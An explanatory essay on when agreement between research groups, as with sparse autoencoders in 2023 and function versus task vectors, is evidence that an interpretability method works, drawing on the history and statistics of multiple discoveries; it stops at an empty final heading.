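# When independent convergence on an interpretability method is evidence that it works

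## What it means for groups to converge, and for a method to work

An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained neural network and returns a description of its inner workings. Research groups often arrive at the same method at about the same time. In a well-known case, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They used a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people could label. Within three weeks, a team at Anthropic published much the same technique in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). A member of the first team later compared the two papers and called the coincidence "a form of replication".

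Whether that description is right depends on why the teams agreed. The technique may pick out something real in language models. Or the teams may have read the same papers and shared the same hunches, in which case the second result adds much less evidence than it seems to. Telling these explanations apart first requires clear definitions of "converge" and "works".

### Neurons, activations and superposition

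A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers that encodes text or an image and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights start at random values, determined by a number called the seed, and training adjusts them step by step until the outputs are good. Nobody chooses the final weights by hand, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers in the middle of the calculation, called activations, stand for. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer, with a single activation for each position in the input.

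Today's language models are mostly transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position a transformer carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a part called an MLP, which works on each position separately and contains the neurons. Both parts read the stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum, which in simplified notation is

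$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $h_0$ is the list that encodes the token at the start, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in layer $k$. Because everything arrives by addition, a researcher can ask what each component contributed.

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read the network one neuron at a time, the obvious approach. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. You learn rather little from seeing that such a neuron is active, because you still have to guess which of its subjects activated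 it.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. Suppose that a network represents each concept by a direction in its activations, which researchers call a feature, and that a layer has 512 neurons. Only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another in that space, but many more can be nearly so. If only a few concepts are present at any moment, the network can store thousands of them on overlapping directions with only a little interference. Each neuron then takes part in many features and looks polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks built for the purpose, but warned that it was unclear what would carry over to real ones. That is still unclear. Barez and colleagues class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai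 and colleagues, 2025) left open whether it is true or merely useful.

Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and which each require a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although the network has not packed any extra features into it. Both teams in 2023 started from the assumption of superposition, so their agreement on it is not further evidence for it.

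### What a sparse autoencoder does

If a network stores many features on overlapping directions, one might recover them by finding a long list of directions such that every set of activations is a sum of just a few of them. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers were working on it in the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a fast way to solve it approximately.

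The researcher first runs the language model on ordinary text and collects millions of activation lists from one place in it. Call one such list $x$. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns $x$ into a longer list $c$, with one entry per candidate feature. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild $x$ from $c$. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used,

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

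Here $M$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, $f_i$ is row $i$ of $M$ and gives the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list. (The Anthropic team used separate tables for the two halves.) Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

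The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a number $\alpha$ that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use a list longer than $x$ to copy $x$ without finding any structure in it. With the penalty, activating a feature at strength $c_i$ adds $\alpha c_i$ to the total, so it helps only if it reduces the squared error by more than that. Most features therefore stay at zero for most inputs. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in whole steps, so it gives no useful gradient for training. Researchers fix the length of each $f_i$ at one because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every $c_i$ and lengthening every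 $f_i$ to match.

The scale varies a lot. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion sets of activations from a layer with 512 neurons. They focused on a run with 4,096 features, and their largest run had 131,072.

The method produces a set of directions without names. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads passages where it is strongly active and writes a description. Cunningham and colleagues scored each description by having a language model use it to predict how active the feature would be on other text, then measuring the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The scores were uneven. Among the first five features in one dictionary, a feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one supposedly for actions scored −0.11. On average, the features scored higher than the alternatives the team tried,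 though only slightly in the model's last layer.

The loss doesn't refer to concepts or to what the language model later does with $x$, so an autoencoder can reach a low loss with features the model doesn't use. It also means that the model's later behavior can be used to check the features. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that is active on Arabic script, and when they set it to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. The autoencoder had no access to those predictions during training, so the result is evidence from outside the fitting process.

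### Three kinds of convergence

In 2023 the clearest convergence was on a method. Two teams were working on the same problem (polysemantic neurons), favoured the same explanation, and knew that mathematicians already had tools for problems of that kind. Their choice of the same tool is some evidence that it was sensible to try, and perhaps a bit more than that. Bricken and colleagues report that they had also tried to build networks free of superposition, and had tested several classical dictionary-learning algorithms, before they settled on the autoencoder. A choice made after comparing alternatives counts for more than a first guess. Still, two teams can choose the same method without having observed the same thing in a language model.

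Groups can also converge on a finding, a claim about models that could have turned out false. Both papers reported that their features were easier to interpret than the units they compared them with, such as single neurons. Either team could have failed to see this, so their agreement is some evidence for the claim. The Anthropic team, which had studied a one-layer model, took some confidence from others finding interpretable features in deeper models. Agreement is stronger evidence when the claim is more specific. Many kinds of structure would make features easier to interpret than neurons, so two groups could more easily agree on that by luck than on a claim that models trained on certain data have a direction for Arabic script.

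Different methods, such as an autoencoder and an unrelated procedure, may also produce the same finding. That is welcome, but methods can agree on a wrong answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats whether methods agree as a separate question from whether any of them recovers the true factors, and probably an easier one.

Another kind of convergence is agreement between repeated runs of one method, which a single group can check. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models on the same data with different seeds and fitted autoencoders to both. The Arabic-script feature in one had a close counterpart in the other, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations across about 41 million tokens, so the feature did not depend on one model's starting point. But the team said it was among a handful of features they had "cherry-picked" because they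 were easy to analyse, and whole dictionaries match less closely. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers keep the language model fixed and change only the autoencoder's seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common and clear-cut features tend to recur more consistently than rare ones.

When repeated runs of a method agree, the result is less likely to be luck, but it could still come from a fault in the method, because every run would share that fault. Agreement between groups can be stronger evidence, but only if the groups differ in ways that make them unlikely to share a fault.

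Given these distinctions, "a form of replication" looks too generous, or at least too vague. The two teams studied different parts of different models, so neither paper could confirm any particular feature in the other. The second paper supported the broad finding that autoencoder features are easier to interpret than neurons.

### Three senses of "works"

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also reported that they had looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working and found none satisfactory. They relied instead on a mix of inspection, reconstruction error and experience with toy models. When a field has no settled measure of success, researchers may be tempted to rely on a second team's agreement, but that agreement can be evidence about three different properties.

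A method is *reproducible* if other people who apply it to the same network get the same output. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use the term more strictly, also requiring the result to hold on inputs unlike those that produced it. In their example, every man in the training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that is active on those examples might represent "doctor" or "male", and rerunning the method on the same data cannot show which. Their requirement is reasonable, but it also concerns what the neuron means. The narrower definition is useful on its own because repeated agreement can directly establish that a method meets it.

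A method is *faithful* if its output describes the computation that the network performs. Testing this usually means intervening on the network. Barez and colleagues list three things to check: whether a behaviour disappears when the supposed cause is removed, whether it survives when only that cause remains, and whether other behaviours stay the same. Even a successful intervention can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which researchers edited activations along a direction made of two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route that the unedited model did not use.

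That edit might still be *useful*, the third sense, which requires a method to beat simpler tools at some task. Here the comparison is everything. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, the task was to make a model answer in a chosen language. Steering along a plain difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same approach carried out through SAE features scored 42.3. (The two settings worked on different layers, so the autoencoder may not deserve all the blame.)

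The difference between a reproducible result and a faithful one matters most for judging convergence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that shows this difference using a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations. The network was BERT, an older language model, but with entirely random weights, so it had learned nothing. The experimenters passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained the probe to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. On sentences held back from training, the probe's accuracy was well above chance. Presumably random weights still preserve some information about which words went in, and the probe itself learned which words go with a bad review.

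Anyone can repeat this and should get much the same result. Ten groups could do it on ten random networks and agree, but their agreement would be evidence about film reviews and probes, because the networks have learned nothing about sentiment. Researchers can make the same mistake with trained networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that these can encode linguistic properties that their main task does not require. The problem also affects autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders often earned similar scores on random and trained transformers.

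So agreement between runs, or between groups that use the same procedure, mostly bears on whether a method is reproducible. It starts to bear on faithfulness when the groups' procedures could have gone wrong in different ways. Usefulness needs a contest with a simpler tool, however many groups agree. Someone faced with a case of convergence can therefore take the checks in this order:

1. Did the groups report the same finding, or only choose the same method?
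2. How separate were they in their ideas, data, code and people?
3. Given that, how far should their agreement raise confidence?
4. Could a shared assumption, dataset or metric have produced the agreement anyway?
5. Has anyone repeated the result, with the original procedure and with a deliberately different one?
6. Does the method beat simple baselines, and does it give the right answer where researchers already know it?

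## What the study of multiple discoveries shows

Sociologists have been collecting examples of coincidences like the one in 2023 for a century. Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at the idea of natural selection. Robert Merton, the American sociologist who did the most to make such cases a subject of study, called a discovery that several scientists make independently a "multiple" and one that only a single scientist makes a "singleton".

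People tend to feel that when several people make the same discovery independently, that alone is evidence that it is true. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023), which uses pairs of near-simultaneous papers to check scientific metrics, treats multiple discovery as a sign of "the objectivity and reproducibility inherent in scientific methodologies". Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, quotes a letter in which the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton describes the same feeling, saying that a voice two people hear at once "appears to be more real and external". But the theory that sociologists built on multiple discoveries is about why discoveries happen when they do, and has surprisingly little to do with whether they are true.

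### Inevitable, given the ingredients

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly, 2010). The steamboat had five claimants and the electric railway at least six. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

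Their argument is that once the parts exist and enough people want the result, somebody will put the parts together, and if one inventor falls ill, another will do it. This is a good argument for why inventions appear, but it doesn't help us find out whether they work. Nobody needed that help with a steamboat, because anyone could see whether it moved. Lists of multiple discoveries mostly draw on the history of successful science, so their cases were already known to be true or useful on other grounds. Such a list can't show that multiple discoveries tend to be right, because it mostly leaves out the ones that were wrong.

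Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. In a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his thought, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He therefore had to explain singletons, the discoveries credited to only one person or team. He argued that many of them are multiples cut short when one team publishes and the others read the paper and drop the project. The historian Brooke finds one of Merton's arguments among the more plausible: scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would be odd if they had no rivals close behind them. Henry Cavendish's work also supports Merton's view, since many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death and other people made them again.

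Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail. According to the 1961 paper, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had four or more. The discoveries fell within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases, and within two years in another 18%. In 34%, they were a decade or more apart. These long gaps are hard to interpret, because the later discoverer may not have heard of the earlier discovery, or may have picked up some trace of it by a route that nobody recorded.

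Merton knew about this difficulty and collected examples of it. The statistician W. Allen Wallis and a co-author wrote a textbook in which each table was numbered by the page it stood on. An economist then wrote to tell Wallis that a 1932 handbook had used the same system. Wallis replied that a copy of the handbook was almost certainly in his office, left there by his predecessor, and that he might well have looked into it, noticed the numbering, forgotten it and later thought it up "fresh". A scientist's sincere word that an idea was original is therefore weak evidence that it was. The people involved in multiple discoveries have often doubted one another's word as well. Of the 36 multiples from before 1700, 92% led to strenuous disputes over priority, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century.

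Merton explained multiples by a shared cause. He wrote that scientists who make the same discovery far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". They inherit the same stock of knowledge and have their attention drawn to the same problems. He also listed confirmation of a discovery's truth among the benefits of multiples, but added in brackets that scientists have on occasion arrived at errors independently. He did not say how often this happens, and he could hardly have worked that out from his sample.

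Merton also lists visibility as a benefit of multiple discoveries. Scientists overlook many new ideas at first, and a second announcement makes an idea much harder to miss. A multiple can therefore increase a method's popularity faster than its credibility, and the added attention can easily be mistaken for confirmation.

### Energy conservation and the people who expected it

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, gave the most careful account of a single multiple discovery in a 1959 essay on the conservation of energy. He counted twelve people who had grasped some essential part of the idea in the decades around 1840. Four of them (Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz) announced the general principle between 1842 and 1847. Another four, including Sadi Carnot, had concluded that heat and mechanical work can be exchanged at a fixed rate. The rest, including Michael Faraday,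 described natural phenomena as forms of one underlying force.

On a closer look, Kuhn decided that the twelve had not really discovered the same thing. He wrote that historians see in the period "the rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" of the later theory (quoted in Whitty 2014, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*). (The economist Don Patinkin later proposed a test for whether discoveries are the same in this sense.) Kuhn still had to explain why so many of the elements had appeared in so few years, and he named three factors.

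One factor was the discovery of new conversion processes. After Volta's battery of 1800, experimenters found ways to turn chemical action into electric current, current into heat and magnetism, and magnetism and motion back into current. Another was the engineers' concern with engines, which had led them to measure an engine's output as the weight it lifts multiplied by the height. Kuhn's remaining factor was Naturphilosophie, a German philosophical movement associated with Friedrich Schelling, whose followers held that a single power lies behind all natural forces. Several of the twelve had grown up with this doctrine or had teachers who believed it.

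All of these help to explain the convergence, but they are not all evidence for the conclusion. If energy were not conserved, Joule, who measured how much a falling weight warmed water by turning a paddle wheel, would have found no steady ratio between the work and the heat, and the conversion experiments would also have come out differently. Schelling's readers would still have believed in the unity of nature, because they believed in it before anyone had measured anything. So a dozen people who agree because they share that belief add nothing to the evidence for it. They were right, and the belief may have led people to look for a quantity that they might otherwise have missed, but only the measurements gave anyone a reason to think it true.

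The assumption of superposition played a somewhat similar role for the two teams of 2023. The comparison isn't quite fair, because *Toy Models of Superposition* had at least produced superposition in small networks, while Schelling had no comparable demonstration of his idea.

### What blind chance would produce

Merton thought that multiple discoveries are common because the time is ripe for them. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out that we should expect a fair number of them even without ripeness. If a thousand blindfolded people each reach for a random apple on a tree with a thousand apples, some apples will have two or three hands on them, simply because nobody can see where the others are reaching.

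The number of hands on an apple follows, very nearly, the Poisson distribution. If the average number of hands per apple is $\mu$, the probability that a given apple has exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

With a thousand people and a thousand apples, $\mu$ is 1. The probability that nobody touches a particular apple is then $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, and the probability that exactly two people do is $e^{-1}/2$, or 0.184. Multiplying by a thousand gives the expected numbers. These are comparable to Merton's counts because the total number of multiples is 264 in both.

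| People who reach the same apple | Expected by chance | Merton's sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | left out |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The model fits the first few rows remarkably well. If it is even roughly right, singletons outnumber multiples and more than a third of the possible discoveries go unmade, which fits poorly with the claim that singletons are the exception. The psychologist Dean Simonton, who spent a decade gathering 1,434 multiples, developed this chance interpretation at length.

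The Poisson model breaks down in the last row, where it predicts fewer than one case with six or more discoverers and Merton had eleven. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in Merton's list, in Simonton's, in a database of protein structures and in a collection of their own, and concluded that the Poisson model is wrong. It probably fails because some discoveries are more obvious and easier to make than others. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner had already objected in 1983 that researchers don't work independently of each other either, since news of one discovery puts other people off the problem. The counts alone can't show how discovery works, because models with quite different mechanisms can predict the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody ever makes.

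All of these models lack a variable for whether a discovery is true, and this omission is more important for anyone who hopes to learn from convergence whether a method works. The models include researchers, potential discoveries and sometimes communication between researchers. One can fit them to the number of people who made each discovery without knowing whether any of the discoveries were true.

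Li and colleagues take their results to support the inevitability of science, even though they reject Merton's arithmetic. From a database of over 40 million articles, they picked 12,564 that had at least 100 citations and that later authors tended to cite without also citing the older works behind them, a sign that the paper had displaced its predecessors. They counted two of these papers as sibling breakthroughs if both had the same most-cited reference. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for instance, both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work. This may be a reasonable way to find papers that solve the same problem, but it finds them by their common ancestor, which anyone judging independence would want to discount. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) uses an even looser definition, which lets several papers by the same authors count as a simultaneous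 breakthrough. Both definitions suit what the researchers wanted to study, but "multiple" in a modern dataset may not mean what Merton meant by it.

### How often researchers duplicate one another

Lists of famous coincidences don't show how often such coincidences occur because, as Merton admitted, historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure this rate, which is needed to judge how striking a coincidence is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings their results together.

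In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Nearly two thirds said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when they are surveyed, the 1.2% figure suggests a risk of around 2.5% per project.

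Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data that did not rely on anyone's memory. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, deposit their finished models in a shared database before they publish, and the deposits usually stay confidential until publication. The database shows when two teams were working on closely related proteins before either had seen the other's result. This happened with 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

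Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in articles on evolutionary medicine, where a new word often means a concept has been borrowed from another field. Of 3,488 words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use, 197 (5.6%) entered through more than one paper in the same year. Some of these were words that the same authors used in two of their own papers, and Clancy thinks the true figure is closer to 2 or 3%.

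Patents give a far lower number. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office had to hold a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. There were 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, equivalent to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a comparable period. This may well understate how often people have the same idea, since inventors have good reason to search existing patents and abandon ideas they find there.

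The rates are hard to compare because each depends on how alike two results must be to count as the same discovery. Still, they suggest that not every discovery has several other people about to make it. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing your idea stays at 3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is 54% (0.97^20). At 2% a year, it is 67%. These odds are for average ideas. Ideas that are obviously going to be important attract more people, and Clancy judges that independent discovery is relatively common for them and uncommon for the rest.

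Merton was probably wrong about ordinary papers and closer to the truth about celebrated ones. A rate of a few per cent makes convergence unlikely for any one interpretability project, but some cases are still to be expected across the field. If a field had 400 projects a year and a rate of 2.5%, about ten would be scooped annually, and those ten would get attention as coincidences while the other 390 would not. The rate must be higher still for a conspicuous problem that many groups are working on, as they were with polysemantic neurons in 2023.

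### What happened when scientists stopped reading one another

If shared conditions cause convergence, cutting the connection between two groups should reduce it. The First World War cut such connections on a large scale. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), as described by Clancy, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that international conferences between the two sides largely stopped. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%.

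To see how this affected research, the economists translated the titles of scientific papers into English, reduced the words to their stems and used a statistical technique to score how similar any two titles were in topic. For each paper, they found the five closest titles from each group of countries. Before 1914, an American paper was about as close to its nearest German and Austrian counterparts as to its nearest American ones. During the war, the similarity to papers from the other side fell slightly each year. It stopped falling after the war, when journals circulated again, but did not fully recover while relations remained cold.

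Titles show what people worked on but not what they found, so the study can't show whether the two sides would have agreed about any particular result. The war also gave each side different urgent problems, which may explain part of the drift. Even so, the figures are strong evidence that much of what looks like parallel discovery in peacetime depends on people reading the same journals. Groups that study language models read one another's papers within days, so their situation is much closer to that of scientists in 1913 than in 1917. When they choose the same technique in the same month, the first explanation to consider is that they read the same papers.

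During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole areas on which Americans did comparatively little, such as the work that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold led in Moscow. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, was stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet scientists turned out to have done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Their theorems were true even though no American had converged on them. Americans were not working in those areas, so the lack of a second discoverer was not evidence against the theorems. We should therefore be a bit wary of treating a second discoverer as strong evidence for a result.

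### N-rays

None of this yet shows that scientists can converge on something false. They can, and the best-known case involved a great many of them.

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after his city. X-rays had been discovered only eight years earlier and radioactivity seven, so physicists might well have hoped to find another new radiation. N-rays supposedly made a small electric spark or a faintly glowing phosphorescent screen a little brighter. Observers let their eyes adjust to a darkened room, then judged the change by eye. Other scientists soon reported seeing it too, and later reported N-rays from metals, nerves and muscles. By the usual count, about 120 scientists published some 300 papers on N-rays within a few years.

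Most of the confirmations came from France. Several prominent physicists in Britain and Germany tried the experiments and saw nothing, which believers could attribute to poor technique or untrained eyes. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot in Nancy. Blondlot showed him how an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and read off where the glow was strongest. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings stayed the same. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the observer's eyes supposedly emitted rays that helped him see a dimly lit clock. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood, and the observer did just as well. Wood published an account in *Nature* that September, and interest in the rays outside France collapsed almost at once.

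Blondlot's supporters were mostly honest, and many were competent. Their reports agreed because they all used the same kind of detector, a human eye at the limit of what it can see, and all knew what they were supposed to see. A hundred more observers with the same training would have agreed with them. Wood settled the matter in an afternoon by changing something that should have altered the observations if the rays existed.

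The case also shows why lists of multiple discoveries are misleading about truth. They include only successful discoveries, so they rightly omit N-rays, which do not exist. But as far as the people who reported seeing N-rays in 1903 could tell, they had the same kind of agreement as the discoverers on those lists.

### When truth is part of the explanation

A multiple discovery shows that an idea was within reach of people with a certain training, tools and set of problems. Showing that the idea is true takes a further argument, although an idea's truth can be part of the reason people converge on it.

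The strangest coincidence that Whitty discusses is the double discovery of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in the formulas for sums of powers, such as $1^3 + 2^3 + \dots + n^3$. Takakazu Seki's account was published posthumously in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's was published posthumously in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who looked into possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures judged the discoveries independent. Both men found the numbers partly because both were interested in sums of powers, which is a shared condition of Merton's kind. But that shared interest doesn't explain why their values matched. They matched because anyone who works out the formulas correctly will get the same fractions.

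Something similar can hold outside mathematics. *Classics in Historiography of Science* contrasts two projects that society was keen to see succeed. Sailors needed a way to find their longitude, and astronomers eventually learned to calculate it from the position of the Moon. Phrenologists wanted to read a person's character from the shape of the skull. Only the astronomers could succeed, because the Moon's motion is regularly related to longitude, while skull shape is unrelated to character. If several people independently develop a lunar method that gives ships' correct positions, they can all do so partly because the underlying theory is true.

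This is the strongest case for multiples, and it depends on what counts as reaching the idea. Many people could come to believe and practise phrenology, but none of them could develop a version that passed a fair test. Truth helps explain a convergence only where a false idea would have failed when its discoverers used it, before they came to agree.

Independent results can share a weak point even after passing a demanding test. Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman separately proved a conjecture about matrices that had been open since 1926. Both relied on the same inequality from geometry, which itself had two discoverers in the 1930s. If the inequality had been wrong, both proofs would have failed. Mathematicians trust the theorem because they can check the proofs, including the inequality, and it hardly matters to them how many people proved it.

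The 2023 claims about sparse autoencoders fall on both sides of this distinction. The scores that Heap and colleagues got from random networks show that two teams could have agreed that their features scored well even if the features reflected nothing the models had learned. But if a second team switched off a feature in its own model and the predictions got worse, as they did with the Arabic-script feature, it would be agreeing with a claim that its test could have contradicted.

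## Checking that the groups found the same thing, and found it separately

Kuhn's twelve pioneers of energy conservation turned out to have discovered rather different things. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in interpretability, where two papers with similar titles and diagrams can make different claims. Don Patinkin's test for whether discoveries are the same, worked out for a dispute among economists, is a good place to start.

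### Patinkin's central-message test

John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936) argued that an economy can stay stuck with high unemployment because people and firms spend too little. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki had published related ideas a few years earlier, and so had a group of Swedish economists, the Stockholm School. Economists often cite Kalecki and Keynes as an example of Merton's multiples. In *Anticipations of the General Theory?* (1982), Patinkin argued that neither Kalecki nor the Swedes had anticipated Keynes's theory. They had mostly worked on other problems, he said, and had treated even similar problems differently.

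This verdict rested on a general rule. As Patinkin (1989) put it in *Michał Kalecki and the General Theory*, a scientist should get credit for a discovery only if it is part of the "central message" of his writings, so that we can see he "really meant it". The rule guards against hindsight, because once you know a theory, you can find sentences in older work that seem to state it, even though the writer attached no importance to them and never followed them up.

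*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, a paper on the sociology of multiple discoveries in economics, objects that the rule neglects the established sociological theory of knowledge. Applying the rule also requires judging what somebody's message was, and readers can disagree about that.

The rule is also limited as a way to judge evidence, because Patinkin designed it to assign credit. A result that its author mentions in passing may deserve no credit and still be good evidence. It may even be better evidence than the main result, because the author had less at stake in it. So it makes sense to use the rule to decide whether two papers make the same claim, and then to look separately for smaller results that overlap.

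### Function vectors and task vectors

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it will probably continue with "Yellow", although nobody has stated the rule or changed the model's weights. In October 2023, within about a day of each other, two groups posted papers reporting that they could extract the task from the middle of the network as a single vector (a list of numbers) and insert it into a run with no examples.

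Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model works in two stages. If $S$ is the set of examples, $x$ the new input (the query) and $T$ the model, their claim is that

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

The early layers compute $\mathcal{A}$, which turns the examples into a vector $\theta$, the task vector. The later layers compute $f$, which applies the rule to $x$ without using the examples again.

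To test this, they run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, say "Plum", and copy the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer $L$. This copy is the vector $\theta$, and using a dummy keeps information about the real query out of it. Then they run the model on the real query alone and overwrite the stream at the arrow, in the same layer, with $\theta$. This second run has no examples, so the model can get the task only from the vector. They pick $L$ by trying out layers on a separate set of queries. Over 18 tasks and seven models, the procedure kept around 80 to 90% of ordinary in-context learning accuracy, while the models without the vector reached 10 to 20%. In a further test, they gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the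 time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors out of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. For each head $j$ they average its output at the last token over many prompts for a task $t$, and call the average $\bar{a}_j^t$. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates anything, and put the average output of one head back in. The head's score is the amount by which this raises the probability of the right answer $y$:

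$$\mathrm{CIE}(j) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a_j := \bar{a}_j^t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt. Averaged over tasks, the scores single out a few heads, and in GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, the team used the top ten. The function vector is the sum of what those heads put out:

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_j^t$$

They add it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. This raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the model was given no examples, counting only queries it answers correctly with examples.

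By Patinkin's test, these are not the same discovery, or are only partly the same. Hendel and colleagues' central message is that in-context learning works by compressing the examples into one vector. They don't explain how the model forms the vector, and they list this as a limitation. Todd and colleagues' central message is that a small set of attention heads carries the task. They say their vectors are not yet a complete account of in-context learning. Neither group tested the other's main claim, and Todd's group carefully called the other finding a "cousin" of its own.

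The closest overlap is in an experiment that Todd and colleagues treated mostly as preliminary. They averaged the whole residual stream over many prompts and added that average to a run without examples, which is nearly what Hendel's group did. On antonyms this worked fairly well at the right layer, with 24.3% accuracy, but across the six tasks, at a fixed layer, it raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues recovered most of the normal accuracy from much the same part of the network. However, they overwrote the stream instead of adding to it, used a single prompt instead of an average, and chose the best layer. The tasks also differed somewhat. So even where the two groups tested nearly the same thing, how well it seemed to work depended heavily on details that a summary would leave out.

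### What later comparisons found

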